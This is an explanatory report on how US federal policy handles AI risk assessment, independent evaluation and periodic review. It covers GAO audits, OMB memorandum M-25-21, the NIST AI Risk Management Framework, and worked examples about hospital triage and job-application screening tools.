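# How US federal policy organises AI risk assessment, independent evaluation and periodic review

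## Who sets AI risk policy in the US government, and what independence and review mean

US federal policy on AI risk is a mix of statutes, presidential orders, instructions to agencies and voluntary standards meant to identify what AI systems could do wrong and limit the harm. The country has no general AI law and no AI regulator. Congress has passed a handful of AI statutes, mostly about how federal agencies use, buy and study the technology, and presidents have added the rest by order. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide requirements as of July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. All of them apply to federal bodies. For the companies that build AI, the government has relied largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers, according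 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The institutions

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, prepares the federal budget and tells agencies how to manage their money, staff and technology. The Commerce Department, which deals with trade and industry, houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that writes technical standards and has no power to fine or license anybody. The government's AI testing center, known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI, is inside NIST. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026 it has also been the lead agency, under Executive Order 14409, for measuring how capable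 new AI models are in cyber operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and investigates how the executive branch spends money and carries out the law.

Other bodies have a coordinating role. GAO listed ten oversight and advisory groups in 2025, including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. In October 2026, President Trump announced another, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job includes outreach to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members.

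### What each kind of document can bind

A statute has the widest reach. It can bind companies and private citizens as well as agencies, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also authorise an agency to write regulations, or "legislative rules", that have the force of law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. No federal statute or regulation requires a company to have a general-purpose AI model tested before release. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed such a requirement as an option for Congress.

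An executive order is a written directive from the president. According to Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, its legal force can come from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from a power that Congress has delegated. An order based on neither has no legal effect. An order therefore readily binds the agencies under the president, but it applies to companies only where a statute allows it. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

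Executive orders can be issued and undone quickly. Under a procedure that President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to OMB, which collects comments from the agencies concerned, and then to the Justice Department, which checks its form and legality. Presidents have skipped these steps for important orders, and Richards notes that the procedure specifies no consequence for doing so. Any later president can revoke an order, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of one that rests on delegated power.

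An OMB memorandum directs agency heads on how to carry out a statute or an order. Agencies must follow it, while companies have to meet its terms only when they sell to the government. The main memorandum for AI is M-25-21, which governs agencies' own use of the technology. This guidance can change quickly. An executive order of January 2025 told OMB to revise the previous administration's memorandum, and OMB had replaced it by April. Delays at OMB can also hold up agencies. In a December 2023 audit, GAO found that OMB had not written the required guidance on buying and using AI, so agencies could not draw up their plans for complying with it.

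Agency guidance is weaker still. It explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its discretion, and the agency can issue it without public comment. In principle guidance does not bind the public, but it can be hard in practice to tell whether a document is binding. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington about the Environmental Protection Agency. In one, the agency had told its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The court declined to review the document, partly because state authorities were free to ignore it. In the other, guidance on air-pollution monitoring carried the usual disclaimer that it was not binding, but state authorities had to act on it, and the court held that it could review the guidance. Companies may feel pressure to follow guidance even when the agency never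 meant it to bind them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard, so a company may use all of it, some of it or none. A voluntary standard becomes binding when somebody with power over the company adopts it, for instance a legislature that writes it into a law or a customer that writes it into a contract. Contracts matter a good deal in federal policy because the government buys so much. Under a Justice Department rule reproduced by FindLaw, the department's guidance may not set binding standards of compliance unless a law expressly authorises it to do so or a contract expressly incorporates the standards.

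### Assessment, evaluation, audit and review

People often use these four words interchangeably. Suppose a federal agency buys a model to screen disability benefit claims. The model either clears each application for payment or flags it for a caseworker, and a flag can delay payment for weeks.

A risk assessment is the agency's judgement, made before it switches the model on, of whom the model could hurt, how badly and how often. For example, the model might flag claimants with rare illnesses every time, or fraudsters might learn what gets through. The assessment should end in a decision about what to guard against.

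An evaluation is a measurement. Testers might run the model on 10,000 claims that caseworkers have already decided, count how often it flags a valid one, and check whether it does so more often for some groups than others.

An audit compares what an organisation did with a stated standard. Without necessarily using the model, the auditor checks whether the tests took place, whether the records support the error rate the agency reported, and who signed off. In 2021, GAO published a framework for such audits, with questions and procedures for auditors and outside assessors covering governance, data, performance and monitoring.

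A review re-examines an earlier decision. For example, after a year, or when the vendor releases a new version of a claims model, the agency checks whether the first assessment still holds and whether to keep using the model. A review is periodic if a rule sets the interval or the triggering event in advance. Without such a rule, reviews tend to happen after something has gone wrong.

An evaluation and an audit can have different results. The claims model could do well in evaluation while the agency fails its audit because nobody kept the test logs. The opposite case is more troubling. If the standard requires the agency to test for errors but sets no limit on them, the agency can pass its audit with a model that wrongly flags one valid claim in five.

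### Four questions about independence

An evaluation is independent when the evaluators did not build the system and do not answer to those who gain from its release. Few arrangements fully meet that test. Four questions help to judge how independent the others are.

- Who pays and appoints the checker? If the vendor of the claims model picks the testing firm and pays its bill, the firm has next year's contract to think about.
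- Whom does the checker report to? A tester whose boss has promised to clear the claims backlog is in a weaker position than one who reports to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also answers to Congress.
- What access does the checker get? An outsider with nothing but the public application form can submit claims and see what comes back. Someone with the model, its training data and its logs has a chance of finding out why it flags the people it does.
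- Who controls publication? If the vendor can hold back the findings, claimants and members of Congress may never learn of them.

GAO does well on most of these. Congress funds it, and it reports to Congress and publishes its own work. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, for a single fifteen-year term from candidates recommended by a commission of congressional leaders, but cannot act alone to dismiss the appointee. GAO has struggled with access. During the 2025 survey of AI requirements, officials at OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet GAO's staff, though the science office sent written comments. In March 2026, GAO addressed two recommendations on AI and privacy to OMB and sent it the draft, but OMB did not comment.

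The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is independent of the agencies it audits, but it can only make recommendations, and agencies decide whether to follow them. In a December 2023 audit, GAO reviewed the lists of AI uses that agencies must keep, which then held about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found some of the data incomplete or wrong. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, GAO reported, three of those agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations.

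Independence from the developer is also separate from independence from political leadership. A NIST scientist does not depend on the company whose model she tests, but she works for a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and that secretary can change what she tests for or whether the results are published. The White House cannot dismiss a private evaluator hired by a developer, but the developer can decline to renew the contract. In the benefits example, one tester can have both weaknesses. The agency's political leaders chose the model and want it to succeed, so a tester who answers only to them is independent of the vendor but still depends on political leaders with a stake in the result.

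This is a practical worry because federal priorities change with the president. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift since January 2025 from AI safety (whether systems act in line with human values) towards AI security (protection against threats such as cyberattacks). A government laboratory that tests for what its leadership cares about would have changed what it tested for, without any developer being involved.

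### Federal policy from 2020 to 2026

Three measures from December 2020 and January 2021 laid the foundations of federal AI policy. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set common principles for how federal agencies design, buy and use AI. The same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act as part of a spending bill, to give agencies resources and guidance. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. That act supplied the legal definition of AI, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. The definition covers both the benefits model and the most advanced chatbot.

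President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the most ambitious attempt to govern AI by presidential order. It contained over 100 requirements for agencies and fills 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order called for a national action plan and for the rewriting of OMB's two memoranda on using and buying AI. The statutes of 2020 remained in force.

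The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure such as data centers, and leading in diplomacy and security abroad. Most of it is about growth, but it also asks for more testing, including having the Commerce Department's center evaluate frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) for national security risks. The plan makes recommendations to agencies and has no legal force of its own. President Trump gave parts of it legal force through separate orders he signed the same month on data center permits, AI exports and ideological neutrality in the models the government buys. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to show the government new models before release (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

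On 29 September 2026, Executive Order 14434 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order keeps the existing statutory definition and leaves earlier statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. The new term therefore covers spam filters, which GAO gives as an everyday use of AI. Wiley adds that the change could cause problems for companies if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and firms' own compliance programmes.

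Use of the new term has been uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that announces a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. A substantive change would have to come through Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for lawmakers and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. That period ended on 28 November. A few days later Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said that from 2027 Congress would not use the term SI for AI in general.

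## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which also supplied the federal definition of AI. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after holding three workshops and taking public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. Version 1.0 remains the latest final version.

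### Risk, tolerance and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The consequences can be good or bad, and the bad ones can affect individuals, organisations, society or the environment. Suppose a hospital's software freezes once a week, delaying each waiting patient by two minutes, and once in ten years loses the record of a drug allergy, which could be fatal. NIST gives no formula for ranking these two risks. The hospital might multiply probability by harm or sort its risks into a grid, but it has to decide for itself how much worse a death is than a short delay.

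AI risks can be hard to measure. A model may behave differently in use than it did in the laboratory, and a hospital that buys one may not know how the vendor tested it. To judge whether a model is better than the people it assists, the hospital also needs to know how often those people make mistakes. NIST notes that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

NIST does not set a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation will bear in pursuit of its goals. Where laws or industry rules do not set one either, NIST says the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance itself. If a system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, NIST says the organisation should safely stop developing and using it until the danger is under control. The organisation still judges whether its own system has reached that point.

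NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI to help organisations look for problems. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. These aims can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data is scarce. NIST asks organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify the result, but does not say which aim should take priority.

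### The four functions, applied to a triage model

The core of the framework is a list of 72 outcomes, grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One outcome is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerances. An organisation can pursue all 72 or choose among them. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, which covers the whole organisation, and then to apply Map, Measure and Manage to each AI system, revisiting earlier steps as they learn more. An online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests ways to achieve each outcome.

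A hypothetical hospital with 40,000 emergency visits a year is considering buying a model that reads each arriving patient's age, symptoms and vital signs and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. A nurse would make the final decision.

Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for AI and what rules they follow. It lists its AI systems, trains staff, and gives its chief medical officer the final say on whether to use a model. Its written risk tolerance is that no triage model may miss more emergencies than the nurses do, in any age group. Because the model comes from a vendor, the hospital needs a fallback plan in case the service fails. It also needs a procedure for retiring the model safely. This stage mainly produces policies, a list of roles and a schedule of reviews.

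In the Map stage, the hospital works out what the model is for, whom it could hurt, and whether AI is the right tool. The vendor trained this model on adults, so the hospital rules out using it for children. Emergency doctors point out that older patients can have heart attacks without chest pain, and the model might rate them as less urgent than they are. Nurses worry that on a busy night they will accept whatever the screen shows. The team estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm from incident reports, experience with similar systems and advice from people outside the project. It then records the model's purpose, limits, benefits and likely harms, and makes a first decision on whether to proceed.

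Measure covers testing. The hospital starts with the most serious risks from the previous stage and records any that it cannot measure. It runs the model on last year's 40,000 visits, for which it has the nurses' ratings and the patients' later diagnoses. The model misses 32 of the 800 emergencies, compared with 40 for the nurses, but it does worse with patients over 75, missing 18 of their 200 emergencies where the nurses missed 12. This difference is not visible in the overall totals because the model does much better with younger patients.

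Old records also cannot show whether tired nurses would defer to the model's output, so the hospital needs a supervised trial as well. It documents its test data, methods, results and uncertainty, and keeps testing after the model goes into use. NIST has since drafted a more detailed method for this stage, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV is test, evaluation, verification and validation). *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) describes a four-stage process that organisations can use to build tests around their own objectives.

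Under Manage, the hospital decides what to do about the results. NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. Using the model for everybody would exceed the hospital's tolerance because of the patients over 75. The hospital therefore leaves those patients to the nurses and uses the model for everybody else. On last year's figures, that would mean 26 missed emergencies instead of 40: 14 with the model and 12 with the nurses alone. The 14 are part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the hospital's precautions. NIST wants organisations to document this risk. The hospital also names the people who can switch the model off and sets up ways for staff and patients to report errors.

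Dividing responsibility with the vendor is harder. If a software update makes the model underrate patients with diabetes, the hospital sees the missed cases but only the vendor knows what changed. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The remaining tasks listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) include sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities more clearly between developers, deployers and users.

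### Who assesses, and how often

The framework's main passage on independence is Measure 1.3, an outcome that calls for regular assessments to involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", "and/or independent assessors". The "and/or" means that internal experts are enough. A hospital can use a doctor from another department, and a software company can use an engineer from another team, even if that person reports to the executive who wants the product to succeed. Measure 1.3 also covers consulting users, outside experts and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides whether to consult them.

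Elsewhere in the framework, NIST is more favourable to outside checks, saying that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. It recommends as best practice that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify and validate it. But NIST does not define an independent assessor, and leaves open who should pay one, what access they should have and whether they may publish. A vendor could meet Measure 1.3 by hiring a testing firm, even if it gave the firm limited access and kept an unfavourable report private.

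Under Govern 1.5, the organisation should plan "ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process and its outcomes", assign the work to somebody, and decide how often to do it. The review covers the process as well as the model, so the hospital would check whether anybody read the error reports, whether the committee met, and whether its rule about missed emergencies still made sense. NIST names no event, such as a new version of the model, that must trigger a review. It also sets no maximum interval, so the hospital could review its process every five years and still satisfy the wording.

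NIST asks organisations to test their AI systems before deployment and "regularly while in operation", and to evaluate safety risks regularly, but does not specify how often. This is understandable because the framework covers systems as different as spam filters and surgical robots, which need different testing intervals. However, it means that each organisation sets the schedule against which it will later be judged.

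### Profiles for particular uses

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or use. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write a "current" profile of what it does now and a "target" profile of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gap. A hospital's current profile might show that it tests models only before buying them, while its target profile calls for a test every six months. Other profiles cover a technology or activity that many sectors share, such as large language models or buying AI.

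The best-known profile of this shared kind is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST published on 26 July 2024 for AI that produces text, images and other content. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organisations identify risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them. It would add little for the triage model above, which only sorts patients. It would be more useful if the hospital bought a second tool to summarise nurses' notes, because that tool might add a symptom that no patient had reported.

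NIST's profile for critical infrastructure is at an early stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan for it on 7 April. The sectors include energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The profile would guide operators towards suitable risk practices and help them tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. *Concept Note* lists possible uses of AI, including agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor a plant's equipment, and autonomous robots with backup safety systems.

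These operators have needs that offices do not. A water company may run decades-old equipment across hundreds of sites, and it cannot simply restart a pumping station that has behaved unexpectedly. Sheh and Stanley therefore emphasise predictable behaviour, resistance to deliberately deceptive inputs, and systems that lose functions gradually and stop safely when something breaks. They also call for rigorous testing but do not specify who should do it. NIST has invited operators, suppliers and researchers to send in examples, sources of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. The concept note does not include a date for a draft.

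NIST is writing a separate *Cyber AI Profile*, which covers protecting AI systems, defending against attacks that use AI, and using AI for cyber defence. It builds on the agency's older Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI Risk Management Framework. The comment period on the draft has closed, and NIST is reviewing the responses.

### The revision

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 framework contains fewer of these references than the instruction suggests. It does not use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", and the closest it comes to the latter is an outcome about assessing the environmental impact of training and running models. Diversity does feature prominently. One of the six categories under Govern gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion,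 and accessibility", and other passages recommend demographically diverse teams.

Cutting those passages would remove some advice about whom to put on a risk team. It need not affect testing for bias, a separate outcome (Measure 2.11) that the Action Plan did not mention by name. In the hospital example, the discovery about patients over 75 came from breaking down the results by age, which NIST has no reason to discourage under the instruction.

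Progress was slow at first. In a presentation on 27 March, eight months after the Action Plan, NIST (2026) still listed a revised framework as future work, among resources "to advance Administration priorities". NIST also said in a notice that a revision was in progress and quoted the instruction about removing references. The December draft is titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", in keeping with the September order on "Super Intelligence". It seems to keep the four functions, since the graphic that NIST published with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The number 2.0 marks a major revision, because under the 2023 numbering rules only a major revision changes the first digit.

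In 2023, NIST committed to reviewing the framework's "content and usefulness" regularly, and expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. The comment period on version 2.0 provides formal input well before that date, though it is unclear whether it amounts to the review NIST described. People can comment on a draft's content by reading it, but judging the framework's usefulness takes evidence of what happened when organisations applied the first version. The revision also shows how political leadership can change a technical standard, since the White House specified some of the edits before NIST had asked anybody how well the framework worked.

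### Does the framework reduce risk?

The main argument for the framework is its flexibility. A small clinic can adopt a dozen outcomes, while a national hospital chain can adopt all 72. NIST can publish one document for banks, farms and software companies, and none of them has to wait for a regulator's approval. The shared vocabulary is also useful. If a hospital's doctors and lawyers and its vendors' engineers all mean the same thing by "residual risk", the hospital can ask two vendors to estimate it and compare their answers. NIST's method also leads people to ask questions they might otherwise skip, such as whether a model does worse with older patients.

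Organisations do not have to prove that they follow the AI RMF. NIST does not certify them or set a pass mark, so a company can choose only the easiest outcomes and still advertise that it follows the framework. An outside auditor could check whether the company had documented a risk tolerance, but would have no basis in the framework for calling that tolerance too high.

There is little evidence that the framework prevents harm. In 2023, NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work and said it intended to develop ways of measuring it with others. The framework lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better documentation, clearer decisions about whether to deploy a system, and a stronger organisational culture. All nine concern how an organisation works. They might well lead to fewer injuries or unfair decisions, but that effect would have to be measured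 separately.

NIST also collects examples of organisations that use the framework. These show that the framework is usable, but not how widely it is used or what difference it makes. A good study would have to compare similar organisations, such as hospitals, with and without the framework and count something that matters to the public, like missed emergencies. This comparison could still mislead, because careful hospitals are probably more likely to adopt the framework. The best design would follow the same hospitals before and after adoption, alongside others that adopted it later.

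The framework is a sensible method for an organisation that already wants to find its own mistakes, and requiring certification of such an organisation might add more cost than safety. But the framework does little to slow an organisation that is in a hurry to release a product. NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone will not create accountability or "provide the appropriate incentives", which have to come from senior leaders and sometimes from a change of culture.

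### How a voluntary framework gains legal effect

Incentives can also come from outside, most directly through a contract. The hospital could make the vendor promise to follow the AI RMF and withhold payment if it does not, but such a general promise would be hard to enforce because the framework lets its users choose what to do. A better contract would name the required outcomes and specify the details NIST leaves open. It might require an outside assessor approved by the hospital, a limit on missed emergencies in each age group, and a new test before every software update. The hospital could then go to court if the vendor failed to meet these specific obligations.

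The framework can also matter in a lawsuit when no contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. As a well-known federal document, the framework gives that person's lawyer a list of precautions that a careful organisation might have taken. Courts do not have to treat the list as the legal standard, but a hospital that never tested its triage model would need to explain why. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* makes a similar point about NIST's separate cybersecurity profile, which it says could become "a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies, and plaintiffs".

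A safe harbor is a legal defence that a legislature gives to organisations that can show they followed a recognised framework when they are accused of breaching a legal duty. The framework remains voluntary, but ignoring it becomes riskier. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, includes a safe harbor. The act bans certain harmful uses of AI, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

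This kind of provision rewards companies for looking for their own violations, which is useful when outsiders would struggle to find them. It also requires courts to decide what "substantially complies" means, which is difficult because the document sets no threshold for compliance. Because the Texas act refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST can change what companies must do to qualify without a vote in the Texas legislature. A White House instruction to NIST about the profile's wording could therefore change a defence under state law.

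## Binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

Hospitals and companies can choose which outcomes to adopt from the AI RMF, but since April 2025 federal agencies have had to follow the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum kept many structures from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, including chief AI officers and yearly inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). OMB makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and ensuring that AI is used safely.

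The memorandum covers AI that executive agencies, including independent regulators, build, buy or have contractors run. It leaves out AI in national security systems and most research. It creates no rights for the public, so anyone harmed by an agency's AI tool would need to sue under another law.

### Which uses are high-impact

The main safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These are civil rights and privacy; access to things like jobs, housing and credit; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and sensitive government assets. For most disputed tools, the decision is clearly important, and the disagreement is over how much it relies on the AI's output.

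OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include robots that could seriously injure people, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of people seeking visas or asylum, decisions about federal benefits, and the hiring and firing of federal staff.

An agency can overcome the presumption by having an official explain in writing to the chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time and must show the document to OMB on request, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. However, a footnote that causes much of the later trouble adds that AI can be part of a process in one of the 15 categories without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

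### The seven minimum practices

An agency with a high-impact use must do seven things:

- Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects how it will perform in the real world, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it can query the system and study the outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get results back.
- Complete an impact assessment. This covers the AI's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessing it. It also includes the findings of an independent reviewer and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.
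- Monitor the AI in use, with tests and periodic human review, to catch harm or changes in performance.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

Phrases such as "when appropriate" give agencies considerable discretion. OMB also sets no maximum error rate. An agency must plan to stop using an AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is.

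An agency that does not carry out the required practices must safely stop using the AI function in question. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance.

### Who may carry out the independent review

According to the text, the reviewer is someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". An outside firm does not meet that description, though an agency could also hire one. If a vendor did all the development, almost anyone in the agency qualifies, including the manager who chose the product. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72% of the deployed uses whose origins agencies disclosed.

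The reviewer examines the impact assessment and points out concerns or gaps. These comments go into the file and to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. That official can accept it despite the reviewer's concerns. OMB wants the official to be at "the lowest appropriate level" and suggests choosing somebody accountable for the results of the work the AI supports. This person understands the work but also has the most to gain if the AI clears a backlog.

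Internal reviewers know how the office works, can often see personal data that outsiders could not, and cost little, while hiring outside evaluators for hundreds of tools would be expensive. But an employee who tells a senior manager that a favourite project is unsafe takes a career risk, and OMB offers reviewers no special protection, guaranteed access to the model or right to publish. The public inventory has a multiple-choice field for whether a review took place, but none for what the reviewer found.

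### Exemptions and waivers

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt in and out where possible, and must still apply the practices "where practicable". OMB does not specify how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last.

Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules, although OMB encourages them to follow the practices. The Defense Department does not have to inventory individual uses, but it must follow the minimum practices except for AI in national security systems and in its intelligence agencies.

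For any other high-impact use, the chief AI officer can waive one or more practices. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB also told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by 3 April 2026. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many practices it has waived.

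Agencies have rarely used their power to grant waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025. Most described a waiver process, but none confirmed an approved waiver. In April 2026 FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department had waived the independent review, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The scarcity of waivers does not necessarily show good compliance, because it is probably easier to call a tool a pilot, or to decide that it is not high-impact, than to ask for a waiver.

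### A worked example: screening job applications

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications for 40 safety inspector jobs. It wants to use a vendor's tool that summarises each application and recommends whether the applicant meets the minimum qualifications.

The agency first classifies the use, which it must presume is high-impact because pre-employment screening is on OMB's list. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explains how to overcome that presumption in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). In OPM's view, the tool's output is typically not a principal basis for the decision if an official reviews the whole application, justifies the decision from that record, and would reach the same result from the original documents. If officials just approve the tool's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

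If staff spend ten minutes on each of the 2,000 applications, the work takes about 333 hours, and the agency can plausibly say that its staff made up their own minds. If staff approve all the recommendations in 16 hours, they spend less than 30 seconds on each person, and the tool's recommendations are in effect the decisions. OPM is promoting AI partly to cut the average hiring time to 80 days, but the more reading time a screening tool saves, the harder it is to argue that the tool is not a principal basis for the decision.

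Suppose the agency wants the 16-hour version and accepts that it is high-impact. It cannot inspect the vendor's model, so it sends the vendor 1,000 old applications that specialists have already assessed and receives the tool's recommendations. The tool wrongly rejects 12 of the 400 qualified applicants. The hiring office records this result in the impact assessment, along with the expected savings, a monitoring plan and a way for rejected applicants to ask for a human decision.

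The independent reviewer, who works in the agency's civil rights office, points out that all the old applications were for desk jobs. Inspectors often qualify through trade licences and years on building sites, which the tool may not recognise. In response, the director of hiring orders a second test with inspectors' applications. This time the tool wrongly rejects 45 of 300 qualified people, or 15%. The director decides that the tool may recommend acceptance, but staff must read every application it would reject. She signs the assessment, and the agency trains its staff and starts using the tool.

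She could also have signed without the second test, since the reviewer has no veto. A waiver would be appropriate in a narrower case. If the agency had to hire inspectors within two weeks of an earthquake, the director could ask the chief AI officer to waive testing before deployment because the delay would impede critical operations. Saving staff time would not justify a waiver. OPM's model request includes the reason for the waiver, its scope and duration, and the controls that remain, such as human checks and audits of a sample.

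Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using an AI résumé screener in January 2026, labelled it high-impact, and had retired it by July. OPM published its more permissive advice the following month.

### The review calendar

M-25-21 and OMB's reporting instructions set the following schedule.

| Task | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | At least yearly | OMB, with a public version |
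| Compliance plan | By 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 | OMB and the public |
| Waiver | Report within 30 days; certify yearly | OMB, with a public summary |
| Impact assessment | Before deployment, then on the agency's own schedule and after significant modifications | The official who accepts the risk |
| Monitoring and staff training | At intervals the agency chooses | The agency |

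The fixed dates mostly apply to paperwork, and each agency decides how often to reassess the AI itself. OMB does require a new assessment after a "significant modification", whereas NIST's AI RMF names no event that requires one. A significant modification is a change to the AI or its use that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A vendor's new model could well qualify, but the agency would have to know about the change to reassess.

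Agencies missed some of the early deadlines. In autumn 2025, FedScoop could find neither a compliance plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. After a 43-day government shutdown, the administration moved the deadline for public inventories from 2 December to 28 January.

OMB's instructions for the inventories let agencies withhold information the law protects, but not information that would merely embarrass them. For a deployed high-impact use, agencies must fill in nine fields about risk, such as whether they have tested the AI and whether people can appeal. Most of these fields are multiple-choice, so the public can learn that a test took place without learning its result.

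### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 are high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, reported 215 of the 445. Both totals include tools still in development or testing, and both depend on how agencies report their uses. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began listing research and development projects.

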